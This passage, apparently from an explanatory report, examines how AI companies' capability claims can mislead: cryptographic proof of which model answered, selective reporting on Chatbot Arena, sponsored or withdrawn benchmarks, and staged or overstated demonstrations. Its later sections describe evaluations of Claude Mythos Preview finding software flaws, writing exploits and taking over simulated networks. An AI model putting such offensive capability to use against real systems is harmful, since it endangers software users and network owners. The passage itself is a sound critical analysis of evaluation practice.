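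A published hash is harder to fake. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If Meta had published the hash of the weights behind its 1417 score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have found that its hash was different. Hashes are less useful to outsiders when the weights are secret, because outsiders have no file to check. They still help an auditor with inside access, since a company that has published a hash cannot later present another checkpoint as the one it tested. But a hash does not show which weights produced a given answer.

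Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) describes a way to link the model that was tested to the model that is sold. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners built FlashProve, a prototype that uses a kind of cryptographic proof called a zkSNARK. Such a proof lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it, in this case the model's weights.

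The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests. After the model answers a request, the company generates a proof, about 19 megabytes in size, that the committed weights produce that answer from that input. Checking the proof requires the fingerprint, the input and the answer, and takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

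An evaluator could check answers from the model it tested and the model customers get against the same fingerprint to confirm that they are the same model. This check would also expose a company that secretly used a more expensive model to raise its scores. Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) attributes this second use to the researchers.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that generating proofs took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That is a big improvement on the only earlier proof for this model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, but it is still too much computing to prove every answer.

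An evaluator could check only a random sample of the answers, though. Suppose a company used a stronger model for 10% of the questions in a test. An evaluator who afterwards demanded proofs for 30 randomly chosen answers would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching at least one substitution. On a test of 1,000 questions with answers of similar length, those 30 proofs would bring the total computation to just under four times the normal amount, which is practical for an important safety test.

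The prototype's other limits are more serious for now. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) reports that the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far too few for the long reasoning of current models. The prototype also requires the model to always choose the most likely token, and it works with a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Commercial models often choose among several likely tokens and use other kinds of arithmetic, so a proof about the whole-number version would not automatically apply to the product. Radar Digital also describes each proof as covering a single token of the answer, while Pogorelec describes one proof per request. If Radar Digital is right, long answers would need hundreds of proofs or more.

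The code may also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is secure. It also wrote a slow proof checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast checker on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Sizov reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system.

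Hardware attestation is a more practical alternative today. A chip signs a statement about the software running on it, and the customer checks the signature. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a comparison of the two approaches by the technology company noze, notes that Nvidia's guarantees for its H100 chip exclude sophisticated physical attacks.

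Even a perfect version of FlashProve would identify only part of a tested system. It would prove which weights produced an answer to a given input, but not which filters screened the request or which tools the model used to gather information. It also would not show how many answers the company had generated. Each of the 1,024 attempts that OpenAI's preview made at a puzzle could have come with a valid proof, and a reader who saw only the final answer and its proof would not have known about the other 1,023.

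## How can the choice of tests and results flatter a model when every number is true?

Hiding failed attempts at a puzzle is one form of selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. By the time a company launches a model, it has usually tested many versions on many benchmarks with many settings, and it publishes only some of the results. Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published number is accurate, and in the simplest case we can calculate by how much.

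### The best of 27

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a chatbot in a ranking like Chatbot Arena, each with a true rating of 1,300. The measured ratings will scatter around 1,300, because each is based on a limited number of votes and so depends partly on luck. In this example, the standard deviation of the scatter, roughly its typical size, is 10 points.

If the company entered only one version, its rating would be as likely to be too low as too high. When it enters 27 and publishes only the highest rating, that rating is almost certain to be too high. A single version has about a 2.3% chance of scoring above 1,320, which is two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or a little under half.

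On average, the best of n equal versions scores this many standard deviations above the true level:

E = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x. The formula adds up every case in which any one of the n versions scores x and the other n − 1 all score less.

| Versions tested | Expected lead of the best one (standard deviations) | Expected lead if the noise is 10 points |
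|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

So the company can expect to publish a rating of about 1,320 for a model whose true rating is 1,300. A model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of contests, an advantage few users would notice, but 20 points can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

Real versions differ in quality, which makes selection less misleading. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's measured rating will be about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. If true quality varies by 30 points, the winner will lead by about 63 points, of which only about 6 are luck. It is sensible for a company to try many versions and sell the best one, but reporting the winning score as if it were a fresh measurement is a mistake.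 Testing the winner again and publishing only the new score would remove the luck.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, written partly by employees of the AI company Cohere, is the best-known study of this kind of selection. It collected a random sample of Arena contests from January to March 2025, asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. This method is approximate, since models sometimes misidentify themselves. It found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the small company Reka, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rises to 43 when the models it was testing on the Arena's separate vision ranking are included.

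The Arena published ratings only for released models, so a company could test many versions, release the one voters liked best, and leave no public trace of the others.

We don't know how much Meta gained from this. The researchers could not see the private ratings, and Meta was preparing Llama 4 models of several sizes, so the 27 were probably not all candidates for the same place in the ranking. The calculation above shows how much luck could have contributed if they had been.

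The researchers' simulation of the possible gain is the weakest part of the paper. The preprint's summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. By the table above, those figures require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Chance variation in the votes is too small to produce that spread, so the simulated variants must have differed in quality, and much of the simulated gain would have come from finding a better model.

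The Arena's operators raised a similar objection in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They wrote that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate is plausible, because a rating from 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal versions would score about 14 points too high.

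The researchers' live experiments are more convincing. They entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

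LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that could publish only the higher score would have gained four places from that noise.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the Arena favoured large companies. The Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised that a future policy would state that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. A small laboratory that did not know it could test several variants would have benefited little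 from being allowed to.

Private testing also gives companies data, because a company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt that visitors send to that model. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. These prompts help a company prepare for later contests because some recur. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

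To measure how much the Arena data helped, the researchers trained a small model three times, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena contests. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. As the share of Arena data increased, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, did not improve. The Arena data seems to have taught the model to give the kind of answers that win on Arena-Hard without making it more knowledgeable.

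The experiment used Arena-Hard, where an AI model judges the answers, whereas people vote on the live Arena. The Arena correctly objected that the experiment did not show that training on Arena data would more than double a model's win rate on the live site. But rankings on Arena-Hard closely match those on the live site, so such training would probably help there too, though the experiment did not measure by how much.

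Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the released model's rating as provisional until 2,000 people had voted on that model. New votes reduce the effect of luck, but half of it remains if Arena averages 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones. They don't correct for a company tuning a version to voters' tastes, as Meta did with its experimental Llama 4, because the new voters have much the same tastes. The researchers had asked for the number of variants each company tested and all their scores, which would be more useful to readers, but Arena's list of planned changes did not include this.

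### Choosing what goes into the launch table

Critics of machine-learning research have catalogued 44 questionable practices that fall short of fraud. Many consist of choosing settings, rival models or benchmarks after seeing the results. A company can make all these choices without publishing a wrong number, and some examples are easy to find in launch material.

A company can flatter its own model by giving it more attempts than its rival. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini's score came from a method that sampled 32 answers to each question and usually took the most common one, while GPT-4's came from a single answer after five worked examples. Google had labelled the methods, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch, but a buyer couldn't tell from the headline comparison how the models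 performed under the same method. Google's technical report included those fair comparisons. With GPT-4's method, Gemini scored 83.7% and lost. With 32 samples for both models, GPT-4 scored 87.3%, which cut Gemini's lead from 3.6 points to 2.7.

A company can also choose a weak baseline, meaning a poor result for whatever it compares its new model with. For example, OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a less favourable harness.

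A company can also use a different version of the model for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" in this way. Meta's announcement supports at least part of this, since the Arena rating in it belonged to a special chat version. If each row of a table comes from whichever version did best, the table combines scores from different versions, and a customer may not be able to buy one model with both the coding score and the conversation score.

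Companies can also stop reporting a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and several other leading models. Dropping MMLU is reasonable because the best models score above 90% and it no longer separates them. But the paper warned that a company may also drop a test because of its cost or to suit the company's product positioning. Readers cannot tell from a missing score which reason applies. The omission also hurts smaller developers. Indian companies had their strongest results on these two tests and could no longer compare them with results from the leading companies' latest models.

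Charts can mislead even when the labels are correct. If a bar chart's axis starts at 70% instead of zero, a model that scores 80.9% gets a bar more than twice as tall as one that scores 74.9%. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it presented a chart in which GPT-5's score of 52.8% had a taller bar than an older OpenAI model's 69.1%. The 69.1% bar was the same height as the bar for another older model's 30.8%. Anyone who looked only at the bars would have got the wrong ranking. The mistake was probably due to carelessness. OpenAI quickly admitted it, and the chart in its written post was correct.

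The most important choice is which benchmarks to include. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests. Luck and small differences in strengths will put each model ahead on about ten of them, so each company can publish a table of only the tests its model won. Both tables are accurate, and together they would show that the models are about equal, but each company's customers see only one.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of a single model. Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

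This result means that customers can seldom compare two launch posts line by line, because most benchmarks in these announcements have no counterpart in a competitor's. A company that wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison would therefore not stand out. But the result does not prove that the companies were hiding bad scores. Some of the models generate images or sound and need their own tests, and some benchmarks were too new for everyone to have adopted them. The researchers also left out system cards, where companies often publish more scores.

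Companies can also choose what they say a benchmark measures. Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that included LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes listed it under "reasoning", and xAI once used it as evidence of "cost-efficient intelligence". The label doesn't change the score, but a buyer who reads that a model leads in reasoning will expect it to do more than program well.

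Companies also keep citing benchmarks after faults in them become known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after this criticism. A high score on those questions may partly measure agreement with wrong answers.

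### When the seller writes or pays for the exam

Baack and colleagues also counted 36 benchmarks, about one in six of their collection, that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used to test its own models. OpenAI alone had highlighted ten of its own. Developers have legitimate reasons to write tests, since they know what their customers ask models to do, and a good benchmark can cost more than a university group can afford. But a developer that owns a test can choose tasks that suit its model, study the answers, and decide whether to publish the results. It can get some of the same advantages by paying somebody else to write the test, and readers may not know about the payment.

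This happened with FrontierMath, a math benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had written the problems. OpenAI's funding of the work became public only in December, when the company announced o3's record score on the benchmark.

Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. So OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could study the problems in advance.

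Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a funder, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or could see the answers. But the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and many of them still did not know. Epoch admitted that it should have told them systematically. Some might have refused to write problems for a company that could use them to improve its products.

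Access to the problems could have let OpenAI inflate o3's score. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI promised not to train on them, but only verbally, which makes the promise hard to enforce. Even if OpenAI kept it, the company could have run many checkpoints on the problems and picked the one that did best, which would be the best-of-27 problem again with mathematics problems instead of votes. No outsider could check whether OpenAI did either of these things, but there is no evidence that it did. If it had trained o3 on the solutions, we would expect a score well above the roughly 25% it announced.

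Epoch's main remedy was the set of 50 problems with secret solutions. If a model does much better on the other 250 problems, its developer has probably used their solutions. This test can catch only large effects. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, chance could plausibly explain a gap of less than about 13 percentage points. OpenAI would also receive the 50 problem statements, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

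Epoch also promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the start of future projects. It now lists donations of $70,000 or more on its website, including $70,000 that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. Disclosure lets readers decide how much weight to give a sponsor's record score, which they could not do in December 2024, but it does not remove the sponsor's influence.

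### Home-made exams that a rival won

A competitor's model can come first on a company's own benchmark. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, which tests models on office work from 44 occupations, such as writing reports and building spreadsheets. Experts compared each model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work rated at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of 220 tasks. OpenAI published this result itself, which is good evidence that it had not built the test to make its own models win.

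GDPval also shows how easily a different selection of tasks could have changed the winner. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) broke the results down by file type. On plain-text tasks, GPT-5 beat the human professional 22% of the time, while Claude did so 14% of the time. On PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, Claude's win rates were between 45% and 48%. *GDPval* (2025) explains that the experts judged appearance as well as correctness, which may have helped Claude with these files. If OpenAI had built a plain-text benchmark, it could have truthfully announced that GPT-5 was ahead of Claude, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that the choice of file format had decided the result.

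In a more recent example, Google published a benchmark of 544 easy questions in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of reliability. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the main scoring rule requires a model to answer consistently across the variants and across repeated attempts. The best model did this for 92.4% of the families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Another OpenAI model came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third.

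Google deserves credit for publishing a ranking it did not win, but its choice of questions may have affected the order. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's. Questions that exposed a weakness of Gemini or Claude therefore had more chances to get into the test than questions that exposed a weakness of GPT. If newer models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the test is slightly harder for Google's models than for OpenAI's. We would expect a company rigging its own test to do the opposite, but the selection still makes the ranking weaker evidence about which model is most reliable than it first appears.

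Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of the exam's questions, and Google holds the rest. Keeping those questions private stops other developers from training on them, but outsiders cannot confirm that Google's own developers avoid doing so. If a future Gemini model ranks first, that result will be harder to trust than Gemini's earlier third place.

These two cases count against the idea that companies build benchmarks only to win them. We can't tell from them how common such honesty is, because we hear about a benchmark only if its owner publishes it. A company that built a test, saw a competitor win and dropped the project would leave no public record, much like a drug company that didn't publish an unfavourable trial.

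### Withdrawing a benchmark

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a corrected set of 500 real software problems, and it became a standard entry in the results tables for new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised developers to stop relying on the test.

It gave two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, so a high score could reflect memory, and some of the automatic checks rejected correct work. OpenAI had audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found faulty checks in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 82 of the set's 500 problems. If the faulty checks rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the remaining differences between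 them were weak evidence of which could program better.

The decision also suited OpenAI. The 80.9% belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and a company has less reason to defend a benchmark on which a competitor leads. But OpenAI backed the decision with an audit, and outsiders have found problems too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "flawed". OpenAI also recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which another company, Scale AI, had built. When a company publishes its reasons and evidence for dropping a benchmark, readers can judge whether the test was bad or just inconvenient for the company.

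## What do demonstrations and showcased examples prove?

As older benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models, companies rely more on demonstrations, such as a proof of an old conjecture, a flaw found in widely used software or a video of the model at work. A demonstration that solves a previously unsolved problem can be better evidence than a test score, because the model cannot have memorised the answer. But a company chooses what to show after seeing what its model did, so demonstrations are especially open to selective reporting.

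Suppose a company announces that its model found a serious flaw in a web browser. A reader could take this to mean that the model did it once, that it does it often, or that no other model can do it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The model did it once | A result that other people can check |
| The model does it at a given rate | A count of all attempts, including failures, on tasks chosen in advance |
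| Only this model can do it | A test of other models with the same task, help and budget |

The first claim is sometimes very easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), gave the example of Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The attack takes a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the code and let anyone confirm that it works.

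A single success is almost no evidence of how often a model succeeds. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, a company that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of having at least one success to show. That success would look the same as one from a model that succeeds every time. A model with a low success rate is useless to most customers, but it can still be dangerous, because a criminal who can make 1,000 attempts and recognise a success needs only one of them to work.

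The claim that only one model can do something is the hardest to establish, because often nobody has tested other models on the same task, or has worked as hard to get them to do it.

### A video and a boast

When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it released a video in which a man drew a duck and made hand gestures while the model commented aloud, apparently in real time. Google later confirmed to Bloomberg that it had given the model still images from the footage and written prompts. The video's description mentioned only that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. In one scene, the model appears to watch a hand make three gestures and then identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. According to Google's developer blog, Google had given the model pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that it was a game.

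Google said the prompts and answers in its Gemini video were real. Most viewers would still have concluded that Gemini could hold a spoken conversation about live video, and the demonstration was not evidence that it had ever done so. OpenAI was more careful and labelled its clips of GPT-6 Astra as edited excerpts, but viewers can't tell how many recordings it discarded.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site marked a problem as open if he did not know of a published solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that others had already published. Weil deleted the post.

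Finding a forgotten paper is useful, as mathematicians said at the time, but it is a much smaller achievement than solving a problem that everyone had failed to solve for decades. The false part of the claim was that the results were new. Only someone who knew the literature could check that, because the solutions were correct and checking the mathematics would not have exposed the error.

### A proof that anyone can check

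A year later, OpenAI announced a much larger result with much better evidence. On 26 October 2026, it published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to determine whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of short conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm would need at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps.

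The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like 2 raised to the power of n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction (log log n)/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed positive c, which makes the hypothesis false.

OpenAI also published a machine-checked proof, written in Lean. An ordinary paper skips steps that seem obvious, and readers have to judge whether each gap is harmless. A Lean proof has to include every step, and a small program checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. Anyone can run that program on their own computer. A false step fails the check whether the proof came from a famous mathematician, a company with a commercial interest in the result, or an AI model that nobody understands.

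Readers still have to trust the checking program, which many people have examined, and make sure that the theorem states the intended result. Green warned that such proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's formulation, and that human experts often need to check it. For example, a careless definition of "running time" could make an impressive theorem trivial. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's but still enough to refute the hypothesis.

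Szeider also calculated how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does better than trying every possibility. The version that achieves the paper's main bound does better only on puzzles with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. The proof establishes a theorem about very large inputs that has no direct practical use, so a reader who learned that AI had found "a faster algorithm for 3-SAT" and expected better scheduling software would be disappointed.

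A proof checker also can't establish whether a result is new. If OpenAI had supplied Lean proofs for the ten Erdős problems, they could all have passed, and the boast would still have been wrong. The novelty of the proof involving the hypothesis was easy to judge, because the hypothesis was famous and many other results depended on it. Fortnow reported that OpenAI had arranged for three specialists to verify and study the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had introduced the hypothesis in 1999. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs, and Anthropic released its own paper. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

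The proof also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. To judge that, readers need to know what else OpenAI's models tried. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. If both figures count problems the same way, the AI was given more than 3,720 problems and failed on at least 3,300 of them.

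That percentage is more informative than any number of successes, but it is still hard to apply to a new problem because it depends on how OpenAI chose the problems and how much computation it spent on each. A mathematician whose problem is harder than the typical one on OpenAI's list should expect a lower chance of success, and one who can use much more computation might do better.

The strength of the evidence also varied within the release, since only some of the papers came with Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains that results about computing time and memory are laborious to put into Lean. In Fortnow's example, the operations are so simple that any expert can see at once that a computer could carry them out quickly, but Lean still requires a long formal argument. The absence of a Lean proof was therefore weak evidence of a mistake. Before Fortnow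 published his post, OpenAI had already supplied a Lean proof for one of the papers he named as lacking one.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Most demonstrations do not come with a proof, and some companies have good reasons to withhold the details. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model to a limited group of organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

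Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. They also wrote that they had identified thousands of serious flaws, and that the model was far better at writing exploits than Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.

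The evidence that the model had found some real flaws was good from the start. Carlini and colleagues described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and other programmers could check both in the code. The researchers also reported the total cost of their attempts on OpenBSD, which was less than $20,000 for about a thousand runs. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, and a less careful company could truthfully have advertised only that figure. The researchers explained that the $50 figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

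But more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For several of these, Carlini and colleagues published a hash of the document describing the flaw or the exploit. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Once Anthropic releases a document, its hash will show that the document already existed in April. Until then, as the researchers acknowledged, the hash does not show what the document contains, and the file could even be empty.

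The comparison with Opus 4.6 was also fairly strong. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since repaired, and Mythos Preview produced 181. This would be a very large improvement even if Mythos Preview had made several times as many attempts. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and the target was a simplified copy of part of the browser without some of its usual defences. So the result shows that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at this task, but not how often either could break into a real user's browser.

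### From 198 reports to thousands of flaws

Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws depended on a sample. It had hired security contractors to check reports by hand before sending them to the software's maintainers. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and coming within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports were equally reliable, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

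A sample of 198 can be large enough to support claims about thousands of flaws, so Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* was wrong to object that such claims relied on "just 198 manual reviews". If Anthropic had drawn the 198 at random, the standard error of the 89% agreement rate would be √(0.89 × 0.11/198), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the true rate would probably lie between 85% and 93%. That would be precise enough to support the claim, whether two thousand or twenty thousand reports remained unreviewed.

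The better objection is that the sample was probably not random. Carlini and colleagues did not describe it as random, and they explained that Anthropic sorts all the flaws and sends the most severe ones to the human reviewers. We don't know whether this raised or lowered the reviewers' agreement with the model. The most severe flaws may be the easiest to recognise, in which case agreement on the rest would be lower. But if a rating at the top of the scale is wrong, it must be too high, so agreement could instead be lower for these reports than for the others. The agreement would also be weaker evidence if the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own. Anthropic could have avoided most of this uncertainty, without adding any reviews, by choosing 198 reports at random and hiding the model's ratings from the reviewers.

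In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the published examples a highlight reel and asked how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code. If a model finds every real flaw but also raises thousands of false alarms, many skilled people still have to sort through its output. Schneier and Lie wanted companies to be required to publish aggregate performance figures, including the rate of false alarms.

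Anthropic had a partial answer. Most of the flaws in its post were memory-handling errors, which an automatic tool can confirm by detecting them when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues wrote that this tool had so far prevented any false alarms in their FFmpeg work. They also asked a second copy of the model to filter out unimportant reports. It is reasonable to judge the whole process rather than the model's first guesses, since customers would use the whole process too. But the memory tool cannot confirm mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that accepts the wrong password, so we can't infer the false alarm rate for those from the FFmpeg results.

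Later evidence from partners made the claim more believable. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. That Mozilla fixed the flaws suggests they were real, since it had little reason to spend time on false reports. The tenfold increase is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than Opus 4.6, because Mozilla may also have searched much harder the second time.

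### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

Within days, two security companies tried to repeat Anthropic's examples with publicly available models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes both efforts. AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding flaws, gave eight models the relevant code from one showcased example, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results on the OpenBSD flaw were mixed. The larger GPT-OSS-120b worked it out in a single run, while Qwen3 32B labeled the code sound.

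AISLE had told the models where to look. An operating system contains millions of lines of code, and recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding that passage. This limits what AISLE's result shows, but less than it first appears to. Anthropic had also narrowed the search for Mythos Preview by asking each copy of the model to concentrate on one file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A file is much longer than AISLE's snippets, but a program could in principle cut all the code into short passages and give each one to a cheap model. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, recommended this kind of broad search.

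The plan works only if the cheap models can also recognise sound code, and Fort's later test suggests that most of them cannot. Given the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, only GPT-OSS-120b reliably recognised it as safe, and Qwen3 32B sometimes did. GPT-OSS-20b and two others reported a nonexistent flaw every time. If ten of a system's 10,000 passages of code contain a serious flaw, a model that flags every passage will find all ten but also raise 9,990 false alarms. The perfect score on the original FreeBSD code was therefore poor evidence of skill, at least for the models that also flagged the repaired version.

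Vidoc Security, the other company, ran a somewhat fairer test. It gave GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 a coding agent, which let them explore the code in a way more like Mythos Preview had. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. Both models found a flaw in another program, Botan, every time. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, and Vidoc knew from Anthropic's post which programs contained a flaw. But the test shows that at least one older model could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

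The results contradict Anthropic less than the headlines suggested. Carlini and colleagues had written that public models like Opus 4.6 were extremely competent at finding flaws, and that companies could probably use them to find hundreds. They thought the older models were much weaker at turning a flaw into an exploit. AISLE's models proposed plausible ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, which falls short of producing a working exploit. Both AISLE and Vidoc said Mythos Preview might still have an advantage at writing exploits.

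### What the outside evidence supported

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, on simulated computer networks. In these tests, a model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a long series of steps to take it over. According to The Decoder, the institute found that Mythos Preview could take over an entire corporate network if the network was "small, weakly defended and vulnerable". Unlike most demonstrations, these tests include a count of attempts. On one network, called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model the institute had tested failed in all 10.

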